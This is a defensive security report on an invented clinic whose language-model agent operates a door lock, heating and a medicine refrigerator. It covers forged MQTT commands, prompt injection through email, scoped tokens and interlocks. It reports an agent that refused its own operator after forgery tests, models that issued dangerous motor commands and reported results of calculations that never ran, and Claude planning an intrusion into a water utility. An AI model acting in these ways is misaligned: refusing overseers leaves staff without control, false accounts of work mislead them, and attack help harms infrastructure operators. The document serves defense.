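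Whichever model decides, its decision reaches the lock as a message. Many device networks carry such messages over MQTT, a protocol designed for small devices on unreliable connections. *MQTT-TLS Profile of ACE* (Sengul and Kirby, 2023), an internet standard on permissions for MQTT, describes how MQTT works. Devices and programs connect as clients to a central server, called the broker. A client publishes a message under a label, called a topic, and the broker passes the message to every client subscribed to that topic.

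In the clinic, the refrigerator thermometer might publish "5.1" under a temperature topic that the agent subscribes to, and the agent might publish "unlock" under a side-door topic that the lock subscribes to. Neither sender needs a list of its subscribers, so the clinic can add a logging program without changing the thermometer or the lock.

Some of the protocol's ordinary settings matter more when messages control physical equipment. At one delivery level, the broker delivers each message at least once, so a message may arrive twice. Repeating "set to 5 °C" changes nothing, but repeating "lower by 1 °C" cools the medicines by an extra degree. A client can also ask the broker to keep a message and give it to later subscribers. If the agent sent "unlock" that way, the lock might receive the order again when it reconnected after a power cut. Commands should therefore name the state the device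 should end in, and the broker should never retain them.

The OASIS standard for MQTT leaves the choice of security technology to whoever builds the system, and its security chapter is non-binding guidance. The chapter notes that clients of one broker effectively trust every other client that is allowed to publish on the same topics. If the corridor camera is allowed to publish on the side-door topic, the lock will act on the camera's commands.

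Censys' *Unauthenticated Message Queues are a Problem* found more than 650,000 internet hosts offering MQTT, about 74% of which accepted a connection without a login. The 74% is rough because Censys' counts of these open hosts are inconsistent. Its figures for South Korea, China and the United States add up to about 537,000, more than its worldwide total of about 480,000. South Korea also dominates the count, and 98.8% of its MQTT hosts accepted a connection without a login, compared with 26.8% in the United States. Censys did not try to publish any messages, so its scan does not show how many of these systems would have obeyed a stranger's command.

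Someone on the same Wi-Fi can still attack a broker that is kept off the internet. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (González-Escarpeta, García Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) explains how an attacker can send false address messages so that traffic meant for the broker passes through their machine first. TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages, prevents the attacker from reading or altering that traffic. A broker password alone may not protect it. *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol* (2026) reports that the widely used broker Mosquitto does not limit login attempts by default, and that a script found the password "1234" in about an hour.

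### Three agents in one home

Zhan and colleagues tested language-model agents that send their orders this way. A Mac mini ran the broker and the agent that coordinated the others. An Android phone ran a mobile agent, and a small Intel computer passed commands to Home Assistant, an open-source program that controls smart-home devices. The system had five lights, three switches, a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. An encrypted private network linked the machines, and the broker was not open to the internet.

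The researchers timed 150 commands that switched a light. On average, a command took 117 milliseconds (ms) from the agent's message to a confirmed change: 36 ms to publish the message, 29 ms to read the light's current state, 28 ms to switch it and 24 ms to check the result. Ninety-five per cent finished within 152 ms.

The researchers compare this with a door lock, which they say takes about 500 ms to move, and conclude that an automatic monitor could intercept a bad command in time. They neither timed a lock nor built a monitor. If a monitor detects the command after 117 ms and its "stop" message takes another 117 ms, it has 266 ms left to decide. Even then, the message works only if the lock accepts a new command while its motor is running. The clinic would do better to hold each command until it passes a check, and only then send it to the lock.

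The 117 ms also excludes the time the model takes to decide, because timing started when the agent published its message. If the agent took as long to decide as Lim and colleagues' model, messaging would account for about 1% of the total time. Fast local messaging would be a reason to keep the broker in the building if something had to react in under a second, but nothing in the clinic does.

### Forged messages and a silent fallback

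Messages in the testbed carried the sender's name, the time and an identifying number. The researchers audited 100 ordinary commands and found these records complete. They then sent the broker four kinds of bad message: one with no sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an old command, and one published directly to a safety-critical topic. The broker accepted all four. The sender's name was only text in the message, and nothing checked it.

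An outsider would first have had to get onto the private network and the broker to do this. A compromised add-on on any of the three machines could also have done it, and the network's encryption would not have helped because the forger would already have been on the network.

The privacy finding needs the most qualification. The researchers recorded all traffic on the Intel computer for ten minutes, covering 280 operations: 50 published messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands. None of it went to an outside address, whereas ten calls to a cloud model sent out about 65,000 bytes. They conclude that local deployment eliminates routine exposure to the cloud. But their three agents used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which run in data centres, and the researchers state that calls to the models crossed the internet. The finding therefore covers only traffic between agents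 and devices. If an agent had to reason about a sensor reading, the reading went to a provider, so the testbed was a hybrid by the researchers' own definitions.

The destination can also change without notice, as when 109 KB of sensor data caused the phone's agent to switch to Anthropic's cloud service. The researchers describe the overloaded model as local, but they list the phone's model as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which runs in the cloud. Either the phone's set-up had changed, or the data moved from one cloud company to another. In both cases the data went somewhere the owner had not chosen. Anyone who can send an agent a very long message may be able to cause such a switch deliberately, which at the clinic means anyone who can write to the mailbox.

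### Losing contact and losing trust

When the researchers cut the phone's Wi-Fi, its agent lost contact for 35.7 seconds, until a backup link over a USB cable came up. Restoring the network took 33.6 seconds of that. When they interrupted only the connection to the broker, the phone reconnected in 9 ms on average, so a better messaging program would not shorten the gap. They call 35.7 seconds a conservative upper bound because a phone would normally switch to a mobile network, probably faster. An attacker who can jam the Wi-Fi could still choose when the gap begins.

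Agents that share information only by message can also lose track of each other. In this system, they copied whole task descriptions into their messages, and within minutes the copies no longer matched. The researchers later added a machine whose agent kept one shared, dated record. That agent had no device credentials, so compromising it would not give an attacker access to the devices.

After the forgery tests, the coordinating agent refused to obey its own operator. This happened once, by accident, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often to expect it. An attacker could try to provoke it with forged messages, which would not need to be convincing because the aim would be to make the agent distrust real orders. At the clinic, staff could then be unable to turn the heating back on through the agent. Rejecting forged messages before the model reads them would remove most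 of the cause.

### Does architecture matter more than the model?

Zhan and colleagues claim that, for agents controlling physical equipment, "deployment architecture determines security posture more than any model-level or prompt-level mitigation." They argue part of this well. A cloud model's provider receives whatever the model reads, however well the model resists attacks. Someone who forges an "unlock" message bypasses the model, so a better model can't stop them.

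But their experiments don't compare the effect of architecture with that of model-level defences. They tested none of these defences and left prompt injection out of their threat model. They studied one home with one broker and did not build or test the fixes they recommend.

The choice of model matters a great deal when the attacker works by persuasion. In the Gray Swan tests, attacks succeeded far more often against one open-weight model than against Google's cloud model. If a stranger's email persuades the clinic's agent to open the door, the command comes from the real agent over the proper channel, so no messaging system will detect a problem. The two choices also affect each other. Moving the whole agent into the building protects the images, but on present evidence it probably makes the mailbox more dangerous.

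So Zhan and colleagues' claim holds for privacy and forgery but fails for persuasion. A check that runs outside the model, between its decision and the device, helps against both forgery and persuasion. The check is arguably part of the architecture, and the claim is much easier to defend if it includes the check.

### Making a forged command fail

The remedies have a natural order, because permissions mean little until the system knows who sent a message.

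The clinic should start by signing messages. In the simplest scheme, the agent and the lock share a secret key, which the agent uses to compute a short code from the text of each command. The agent sends the code with the command, and the lock repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for a new or altered command. TLS is still worth having, but it protects only the link between each client and the broker, and Sengul and Kirby point out that the broker can read and change what it passes on. Because the lock checks the signature, it would also reject commands that a compromised broker had forged or altered.

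Small devices can handle signed commands. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) defines a message format for language models that control cheap microcontrollers. A typical command takes 19 bytes, or 35 with a signature. Without any added hardware, the device software fits in 27.6 KB of storage and 0.6 KB of working memory. The signature is optional because Yang expects a trusted program, the bridge, to check every command before it reaches the device. On a network that others can write to, the clinic should turn signatures on. An ordinary shop-bought lock can't check signatures, so a small computer beside it would have to.

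An attacker can record a signed "unlock" command and replay it, because its signature is still valid. Each command therefore also needs a counter and an expiry time. The lock rejects any counter it has already seen, which stops a second use. The expiry time lets the lock reject the engineer's seven o'clock command if an attacker intercepts it and first delivers it at two the next morning.

These details are easy to get wrong. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), software that issued single-use permissions rejected all 452 attempts to reuse one, but the test did not cover restarts. A lock that loses its counter in a power cut would accept old commands, so it has to keep the counter in permanent memory. In the same project, permissions with future dates passed the check until the developers fixed it. According to González-Escarpeta and colleagues, an attacker may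 be able to replay the first message sent in the fast reconnection mode of the latest version of TLS. The clinic should disable this mode for commands.

Once the broker can identify senders, it can enforce permissions for each topic. It can let the thermometer publish only temperatures, block the camera from publishing commands, and let only the agent and the staff's own app publish on the side-door topic. OASIS recommends such limits and also advises restricting subscriptions that cover every topic at once. The scope and lifetime of each credential should be considered together with the clinic's other credentials.

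Yang's bridge also checks whether the model has permission for a command and whether its values are in range. In tests with five models and a smart lamp, it rejected all 138 calls to reboot the lamp, which the models had no permission to make. It also rejected 78% of the 160 calls that followed an injected instruction, while two versions of a common tool protocol rejected about 1%. The 78% is weaker evidence of physical safety than it seems, because 153 of the 160 calls only copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and most of the rejections were of those calls. The other seven were reboots, and the bridge rejected them all. The checks added no measurable delay.

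*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which studies hijacked robots, points out that a valid signature proves who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the mission is safe. If a deceptive email leads the agent to sign an "unlock" command, the lock will open. The receptionist should therefore sign her approval with her own phone, so that the agent can't sign for her.

The clinic then needs an explicit rule for when the model is overloaded or unreachable. Zhan and colleagues suggest either blocking any switch to another cloud service when the data are sensitive, or keeping a visible record of each switch. The clinic can block switches by setting its router to let the agent's computer contact only the chosen provider. An attempted switch then fails with a visible error.

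Last, the agent should take no high-stakes action on an unstable network. Zhan and colleagues recommend postponing such actions but say that nobody has yet explored how to build network health into an agent's planning. For the clinic, an ordinary rule outside the agent would be enough. The computer beside the lock would send a record of the command to a separate log and open the door only after receiving a reply. A gap of 35.7 seconds would then delay the engineer for that long instead of letting the door open without a record. MQTT can also raise the alarm when a client disappears, because the broker can publish a message that the client left for that purpose.

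### When someone can pick up the computer

All of this assumes that the keys stay secret, but they are in the back office, where a cleaner, a patient who takes the wrong door or a burglar might reach the computer.

Signed software is the basic protection against tampering. The maker signs each firmware update and model file, and the device refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. This matters even for a model that anyone can download, since changing a few critical parameters can ruin its output. Secure boot applies the same check at start-up, when each program verifies the next before running it. This prevents anyone from quietly replacing the operating system with one that copies the token. Microsoft warns that a signature may not show whether the system that built the file was sound.

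Microsoft also recommends attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of which software is running. Another system checks this evidence before it hands over keys or data, and asks for it again from time to time. If someone altered the computer, it would then stop receiving the building token.

Protected execution areas go further by hiding a program's memory even from the operating system. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent, its model and its outside applications into three separate protected areas, using a feature of newer Arm processor designs. Replies were at most 5.15% slower than with ordinary separate programs. The model's own computation slowed by up to 6.6%.

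The protection added little time in a test on slow hardware. The researchers used a prototype on a small development board because no commercial processor offered the feature at the time. One reply from a model with 1 billion parameters took 278 seconds without protection and 290 seconds with it. They expect much shorter times on current phones, but have not yet tested larger models or graphics processors.

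AgenTEE also addresses a different problem from the clinic's. It mainly hides the model maker's and agent maker's property from the device and from each other, and it does not cover physical attacks. It would help if malicious software took over the clinic's operating system, but it would not stop a manipulated agent from sending a bad command. Microsoft points out that protected memory doesn't limit what a program does through the connections it is allowed to use.

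For a small clinic, a locked cupboard, an encrypted disk and a list of the keys to cancel after a theft are cheaper and probably more effective. But the agent has to restart by itself after a power cut at night, so the computer must unlock its own disk, and it will also do so for a thief who plugs it in. The thief still has to get past the login, which gives the staff some time to cancel the keys.

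### What the clinic chooses

The invented clinic keeps its hybrid, but divides the work by what each job needs to see.

| Job | Where it runs | What the clinic gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the refrigerator cold | The refrigerator's own thermostat, with the agent only reading temperatures | Automatic changes to the setpoint |
| Reading the facilities mail | A cloud model that fills in the firm, date and time | Privacy of that mail, and automatic booking during an outage |
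| Checking for a toolbox on camera | A small model in the building that answers yes or no | The accuracy of a large model |
| Turning the heating down | The agent, through a local broker, once the receptionist approves the visit | Visits that nobody has to approve |
| Opening the side door | The same approval, then a signed command that the lock's own small computer checks | Entry when the network or the log is down |

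Mail from strangers goes to the cloud because a model's resistance to manipulation matters most when it reads such mail, and because letters about boilers are less private than pictures of patients. The question about the camera's pictures is narrow enough for a small model, but Radovič and colleagues tested narrow questions about text, not images, so the clinic would first have to try the model on a few hundred of its own pictures. If the model wrongly answered "yes", the receptionist would still have to approve the action.

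A fully local agent would also keep the mail private, but it would put a weaker model in front of the clinic's most exposed input. A fully cloud-hosted agent would spare the staff the maintenance but send every corridor image outside the clinic. With the design the clinic chose, someone must update the broker, replace keys and deal with the small computer by the door when it fails. If nobody at the clinic will do this, it should take the lock off the network and give the boiler engineer a physical key.

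## Limiting credentials and dividing the network

Signed commands keep out a forger who lacks the key, but the clinic's lock will still open for anyone who has it, whether that is the agent, a burglar or a contractor who left last year. An ordinary software fault can therefore have physical consequences. For example, programs often copy their own passwords into log files by mistake. If the password is for a lock rather than an online calendar, a stranger may be able to enter the clinic instead of just reading the calendar.

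The clinic can reduce the harm from a stolen credential by limiting what each credential can access, and by dividing its network so that a thief can reach fewer devices.

### One token and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune, he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. When he connected with that token, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could view live video from their cameras. A reporter for The Verge watched thousands of them send their serial numbers and the rooms they were cleaning every three seconds (*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, 2026). A post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally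 gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* says more than 10,000 were at risk and that an outsider could also move the robots and use their microphones.

Zhan and colleagues list this as a case of compromised credentials, but Azdoufal was using his own valid token. The servers checked who he was but not what he was allowed to do. DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's MQTT broker, which had no list of the topics each client could subscribe to, so any logged-in client could subscribe to every client's topics.

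DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, according to Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums*. It sent out automatic fixes on 8 and 10 February. These closed the access to other people's machines, but DroneXL reported at least one vulnerability still open on 17 February. Gadget Review also mentions a way to stream video without the PIN.

A token that expired after ten minutes would not have prevented any of this, because Azdoufal could have renewed it and reached the same 7,000 machines. Limiting which devices a credential gives access to therefore has to come before limiting how long it lasts.

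### Giving the agent its own credentials

The clinic should start by giving the agent its own identity. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people commonly lend agents their personal passwords, so the records don't show whether the person or the agent acted. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says every AI system should have a unique identity and none should use a shared human account. In the invented clinic, the agent gets a mailbox account that can read mail but not send it. This also prevents an emailed instruction from making the agent email out pictures of patients.

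CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, accepts that operators of older equipment may share privileged accounts, and suggests keeping those passwords in a vault so they are easier to change. An operator at a control panel may not have time to log in during an emergency, but an agent can log in within a fraction of a second, so it does not need a shared account for that reason.

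The next step is to set permissions for each device and each command. After the changes to the clinic's design, the agent needs only three commands: lower the heating, restore the heating and unlock the side door. A small program called a token issuer stores this list and gives the agent a token for one command at a time.

Each token should expire quickly and work only for its holder. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend binding tokens to their holders. The agent's computer signs every request with a private key it keeps, so a copied token does not work without the key. Where more is at stake, the Canadian Centre advises issuing credentials only to a device that has passed the attestation described earlier.

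The issuer replaces the tokens automatically, because staff won't do it by hand every ten minutes. The agent still needs one longer-lived key to identify itself to the issuer, and software should replace that key on a schedule too. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's rule for renewals, an agent may extend how long its access lasts but may never gain permissions.

Finally, the staff must be able to cancel the agent's access quickly. If the agent and the alarm company have separate identities, a receptionist can remove the agent from the issuer's list without cutting off the alarm company. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but any token it already holds works until it expires, up to ten minutes later, unless the devices also check a list of cancelled tokens.

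Narrow tokens offer little protection if the agent can also reach broader ones. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent pursuing a goal may find and use forgotten credentials, and that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The clinic should search the agent's computer for old keys before switching the agent on.

They also warn against asking people to approve every request for access, because people soon start approving out of habit. The clinic's receptionist therefore approves each visit once, which covers the three commands the visit needs. AI companies are trying something similar, where a person approves an agent's plan in advance.

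### Counting what a stolen token opens

The clinic's building token works for six devices. If each accepts three commands, such as unlock, lock and add a key code for a door, a thief who copies the token can give 18 different commands at any hour of the year. Multiplying the number of commands by the hours the token works gives a rough measure of exposure, in command-hours.

| Arrangement | Devices one token opens | Commands one token permits | Hours a year a token is valid | Command-hours a year |
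|---|---|---|---|---|
| One building token that never expires | 6 | 18 | 8,760 | 157,680 |
| A ten-minute token for each of the original 20 commands a day | 1 | 1 | 1,217 | 1,217 |
| Ten-minute tokens in the new design, with two visits a week and three commands per visit | 1 | 1 | 52 | 52 |

Narrow tokens cut the exposure about 130-fold without changing what the agent does. Removing the agent's routine control of the refrigerator and heating cuts the remaining exposure another 23-fold.

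The Cloud Security Alliance does a similar calculation for 100 agents that use 15-minute tokens for two-minute tasks. It finds that tokens stay valid after their tasks end for a total of 21,666 hours a day, but this assumes that each agent does 1,000 tasks a day, which would take 33 hours. An agent can do at most 720 such tasks in a day, which reduces the total to 15,600 hours.

Shortening a token's lifetime does not necessarily reduce risk by the same proportion. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine. A ten-minute token copied at a random moment has five minutes left on average, so a fast attacker might still use it. Malware that stays on the agent's computer can take each new token as it arrives and can also use the computer's private key. An attacker needs only a second to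 open a door, so the lock should accept each token only once.

None of this stops a stranger from persuading the agent by email to request a token it is entitled to. The issuer should therefore release a token for the side door only after it receives the receptionist's signed approval.

### When the token issuer is out of reach

Ten-minute tokens make the agent depend on the issuer. If the issuer runs in the cloud and the internet fails, the agent can't command anything after ten minutes at most. If that happens after the agent has turned the heating down for the boiler engineer, the building stays cold. Staff lose control too if their app uses the same issuer.

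In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, a company that sells login systems, says central login systems work poorly at sites that lose their connection. He advises registering contractors locally beforehand. CISA wants each part of an OT network to keep running without outside connections, and calls emergency access "non-negotiable". It suggests emergency accounts that expire soon and leave a detailed record.

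Operators have a similar worry about certificates, the signed files that authenticate a device's key and expire on a set date. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that operators feared an expired certificate would make a device drop a safety message. Some considered ignoring expiry dates until they trusted the system. That is reasonable for a pressure alarm, but an expiry date on a lock's certificate gives no protection unless it is enforced.

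The clinic can choose by comparing, for each command, the harm if it never arrives with the harm if the wrong person sends it.

| Command | If it never arrives | If a stranger sends it | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the side door from outside | The engineer waits | A burglar gets in | Refuse |
| Open the side door from inside | Someone can't escape a fire | Little | Always works, by a handle that needs no credential |
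| Turn the heating back up | The building is too cold for patients | The clinic wastes some gas | Run on: the heating controller restores its normal setting after two hours |
| Switch off the intruder alarm | A false alarm keeps ringing | A burglar goes unnoticed | Refuse, but staff can use the keypad |

The clinic's door lock can safely refuse commands when it can't reach the token issuer, but the heating can't, so they need different rules. Moving the issuer onto a small computer in the clinic removes the dependence on the internet, but the clinic then has to protect that computer from theft. The lock also needs a clock that keeps time through a power cut, since otherwise it can't tell whether a token has expired.

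Automatic shutdowns need the same care. The Canadian Centre advises small organisations to quarantine a device automatically when it behaves oddly, such as by contacting new addresses. Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, another security company, warned at the same event as Chin that interrupting a process in OT might cut off a base's clean water. The clinic can follow the Canadian advice for the agent's computer, because nothing vital stops when the agent does, but it should not do so for the refrigerator.

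### Zones and controlled links

Tokens limit which commands a device accepts, but anyone who can reach the device over the network can still send it messages. If everything in the clinic shares one network, an infected phone on the patients' Wi-Fi can send messages to the boiler. ISA/IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, addresses this by grouping equipment with the same security needs into zones, which connect to each other only through controlled links called conduits. The invented clinic could divide its network like this.

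| Zone | What is in it | Permitted links |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Patients' Wi-Fi | Internet only |
| Office | Staff computers and phones | Internet, and approvals to the agent zone |
| Agent | The agent's computer, the broker, the token issuer, the corridor camera | One cloud provider, and three commands to the building zone |
| Building | Heating controller, side-door lock, ventilation | Accepts those three commands and sends back confirmations |
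| Medicines | Refrigerator and both thermometers | Sends readings to the agent zone and accepts nothing |
| Security | Front door, intruder alarm | Alarm company only |

The refrigerator's link runs in only one direction. CISA describes this as normal for OT, where equipment pushes data out and accepts few connections from outside. The international guidance on AI in OT from December 2025 favors the same pattern, according to DataFlowX, a security vendor. The OT side sends its data to a holding area that keeps an audit record, and the AI reads the copy there, so it never needs a standing connection into the equipment. The strictest version uses a data diode, hardware that physically passes data in only one direction, so no software flaw can reverse the flow.

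A one-way link suits an agent that only watches. An agent that operates a lock needs an inbound path, which the clinic's design limits to one link that carries three commands. Connections that the equipment opens can also seem safer than they are. A device that uses MQTT opens a connection to the broker and receives its commands over it. The vacuum cleaners opened their own connections to DJI's servers, and that did not protect their owners.

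### What the 2026 zero-trust guides add

Dividing a network into zones still leaves the devices within each zone trusting one another. Under zero trust, the operator assumes that an attacker is already inside the network and checks every user, device and message, wherever it comes from. The two approaches are compatible, and Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* notes that ISA, the society behind the 62443 standards, published a paper in 2024 on using those standards to reach zero-trust goals.

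CISA and its partners published their guide in April 2026. They write that nobody can simply copy zero-trust methods from office networks into OT, because equipment that runs without a break tolerates few interruptions. Several of their recommendations bear directly on an agent:

- Keep the login systems for the office and for OT separate, so that a stolen office password does not work on the heating.
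- Put safety systems in a different zone from the systems that control the equipment.
- Send all remote access through one well-protected machine that asks for a second proof of identity. In the clinic, the heating contractor's forgotten account would end here.
- Set permissions for individual values inside a controller, so that a program may read a temperature without being able to change it.
- Decide beforehand who may disconnect which systems in an emergency.

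They also warn that network divisions weaken over time. People bridge zones with a cable or a USB stick, or write firewall rules that allow too much traffic, so an organisation has to keep testing whether the zones are still separate.

The US National Security Agency followed on 8 October with guidance aimed mainly at military networks and their suppliers. ExecutiveGov summarises its principle as "never trust, always verify" and adds that the agency sees AI built into OT as a new way in for attackers. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the guidance is also for civilian operators of critical infrastructure, but that the agency announced no deadline for following it. A clinic will not carry out either guide in full, but it can buy a router that supports several separate networks and have a rule written for each link in the table. An installer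 could probably do this in a day.

### Equipment that accepts orders from anyone

Much of the equipment can't check the messages it receives. In February 2026 CISA published interviews with operators of water, transport, chemical, energy and food systems. According to Help Net Security, many still use protocols that have no way to verify a sender or detect an altered message, although secure versions have existed since the early 2000s. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Operators also find certificates hard to manage, and sometimes neither the engineers nor the security staff consider managing them their job. Some protective equipment must receive its messages within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that checking signatures would take too long.

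They often put a gateway in front of the old equipment instead. Suppose the clinic's boiler controller is 15 years old and carries out any message that reaches it. The clinic connects it by cable to a small computer and to nothing else. That computer checks the agent's token and passes on only "lower the heating" and "restore the heating".

Help Net Security points out that a gateway does not protect anything beyond it. Anyone who plugs a laptop into the cable between the gateway and the boiler can still command the boiler, so the clinic has to lock the boiler room. CISA warns that an ordinary network scan can knock old equipment offline, so testing needs caution too.

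### The break-in at the Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. In January the attacker got into the office network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, by the OT security company Dragos, reconstructs the attack from more than 350 files recovered by another company, Gambit Security. Most of the files were scripts written by AI.

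The attacker used commercial models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program, and revised them as they failed or succeeded. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and reported on it in Spanish. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

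Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach OT or knew much about it. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server linking it to the control systems and recognised the server's importance without being told. A single password protected the server's login page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker had reached the OT systems.

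A strong password therefore seems to have stopped an AI-assisted attack. The utility had apparently replaced the default password with one that was hard to guess from what the attacker knew about the utility. Dragos describes no second proof of identity on the login page, so an attacker who found the password in somebody's email would have got in. The evidence comes from the attacker's files, which might not record everything.

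Attacks on American water systems in 2026 show what happens without such barriers. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that attackers struck hundreds of systems in at least 12 states. Much of the affected equipment was on the internet when it should not have been, had a default password or no password, and shared a network with other systems.

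At Monterrey the models mainly saved the attacker time and expertise. Dragos found no new attack methods, but says that work that usually takes days or weeks took hours. It concludes that operators must also monitor their networks for intruders. Dragos sells that service, but the advice is sound, because anyone watching would easily notice a long run of failed logins. The clinic could have the lock's small computer send an alert after five rejected commands.

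At Monterrey, a password separated the office network from the controls. The clinic's agent already holds credentials for the clinic's controls, so an attacker who takes over the agent does not need to guess a password. Only the agent's token permissions and network links limit the damage.

### The August and November warnings

US agencies have since described such attacks as a general pattern. On 19 August 2026, five of them warned of AI-assisted attacks on a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. SC Media reports that the attackers use AI to write their scripts and disguise them as legitimate monitoring tools. On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. MeriTalk quotes CISA's judgement that these tools increase the attackers' speed and scale without changing their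 techniques or the weaknesses they target. CISA again recommends narrow permissions and divided networks.

John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media that such advice reaches utilities where one person looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. A clinic may not have even one such person, so its most dependable measure is to keep devices the agent doesn't need off the agent's network. The clinic's agent has no use for the front door, the alarm or the ventilation. If it has no network link to them and no token for them, nobody has to renew, monitor or cancel its access.

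## Putting independent limits on what the agent can do

After these changes, the invented clinic's agent can send only three commands: lower the heating, restore it and unlock the side door. It can still send any of them when it shouldn't, because it may misread an email or the receptionist may approve a visit from somebody who isn't an engineer. The command then reaches the equipment with a valid signature and token, so only a limit that doesn't depend on the agent can stop it.

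In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT. They do allow AI to give advice, and to control equipment if a person can step in and the system can revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should decide beforehand how far the AI's performance may fall before the older system takes over.

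An agent can therefore propose an action as long as a simpler component determines whether the action is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this separating capability from authority. Developers can make the AI as capable as they like, but it may act on the equipment only while a separate monitor confirms that the safety conditions still hold.

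### Six safeguards, in order

The table starts with the safeguards that need the least to go right at the moment the agent makes a mistake.

| Safeguard | At the invented clinic | What must work when the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | The agent has no link to the front door or the alarm | Nothing |
| Make it read-only | The agent reads the refrigerator's temperature but can't change it | The one-way link |
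| Clamp values and rates | "Lower the heating" always means 14 °C, for two hours at most | A few lines of code in the heating controller |
| Add an interlock | The side door's lock has power only at certain hours | A timer |
| Add runtime assurance | A monitor hands the equipment to a simple backup controller | The monitor, its sensor and the backup |
| Ask a person | The receptionist approves each visit | The receptionist's attention |

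The clinic should start at the top of the table and move down only when a safeguard would stop the agent from doing its job. It never needed to go past the second row for the refrigerator, because the refrigerator's own thermostat keeps the medicines cold. The side door needs several safeguards at once, because the clinic wants the agent to open it.

### Clamping values and rates

A clamp limits the values in a command and how quickly they may change. A permitted range of 4 to 6 °C would have kept the clinic's original agent from lowering the refrigerator's setpoint to 1 °C while the bottles were still cooling. A limit of one change every four hours would also have helped, because the agent would have seen the effect of its first change before making another.

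These limits belong in code, not in the agent's instructions. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that analyses X-ray data and can move an instrument's motors. They wrote 50 scenarios meant to provoke a dangerous movement and ran each with four language models. When the safety rules were only in the model's instructions, 15 of the 200 runs produced a dangerous command, and every model failed at least once. When the same rules ran as five checks in the software that commands the motors, no run produced one. Nine of the 15 failures were movements that were too large and four were positions out of range, both of which simple arithmetic can catch.

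The result of zero shows only that the checks stop the dangers their designers had in mind, and the motor controller was simulated. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, point out that such checks miss whatever the engineer didn't think of. In their system for robots, a language model lists the dangers of a command, and fixed rules authorise it, reject it or defer to a person. The system defers when it finds a danger that no rule covers, but a danger the model fails to list still gets through.

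Tripathi and colleagues also saw models report detailed results from calculations that had never run. The agent's account of what it did may be false, so a limit should check the state of the equipment directly.

A designer also has to decide what happens to a command outside the limits. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes an operating system for robots that moves a value to the nearest permitted one only if this preserves what the command meant, and otherwise rejects the command. If a nurse asks for 23 °C in a treatment room where the maximum is 22 °C, setting 22 °C is close to what she wanted. But if an attacker's email leads the agent to request 1 °C for the refrigerator, setting 4 °C would still give the attacker the coldest permitted temperature, so it is better to reject the command and alert somebody.

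PhyAgentOS enforces its final limits close to the actuator, so they keep working if higher-level software fails. Such limits also need protection from tampering. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker who raises a pressure alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. The clinic should set its limits on the heating controller itself and protect them with a password the agent doesn't have.

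Somebody must also turn the safety rules into limits, which is difficult. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals not to mix, into automatic monitors for a simulated robot. The rate of unsafe events was 39.5% with monitors translated by a model without this training and 23.8% with the full system. Even the full system's conditions exactly matched those written by human annotators for only 23% of rules. A clinic with ten rules should write the limits by hand and have a second person check them.

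### Interlocks and safe states

An interlock is a simple mechanism, independent of the AI, that blocks a dangerous command or state. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens, whatever the control panel is doing.

The clinic could put a timer in the power supply of the side door's lock, so that the motor has power only between 6:30 and 8:00 on weekdays, when engineers come. A forged, mistaken or wrongly approved command at two in the morning would do nothing. The timer cuts the time an attacker could open the door from 168 hours a week to 7.5, and nobody has to do anything for each visit.

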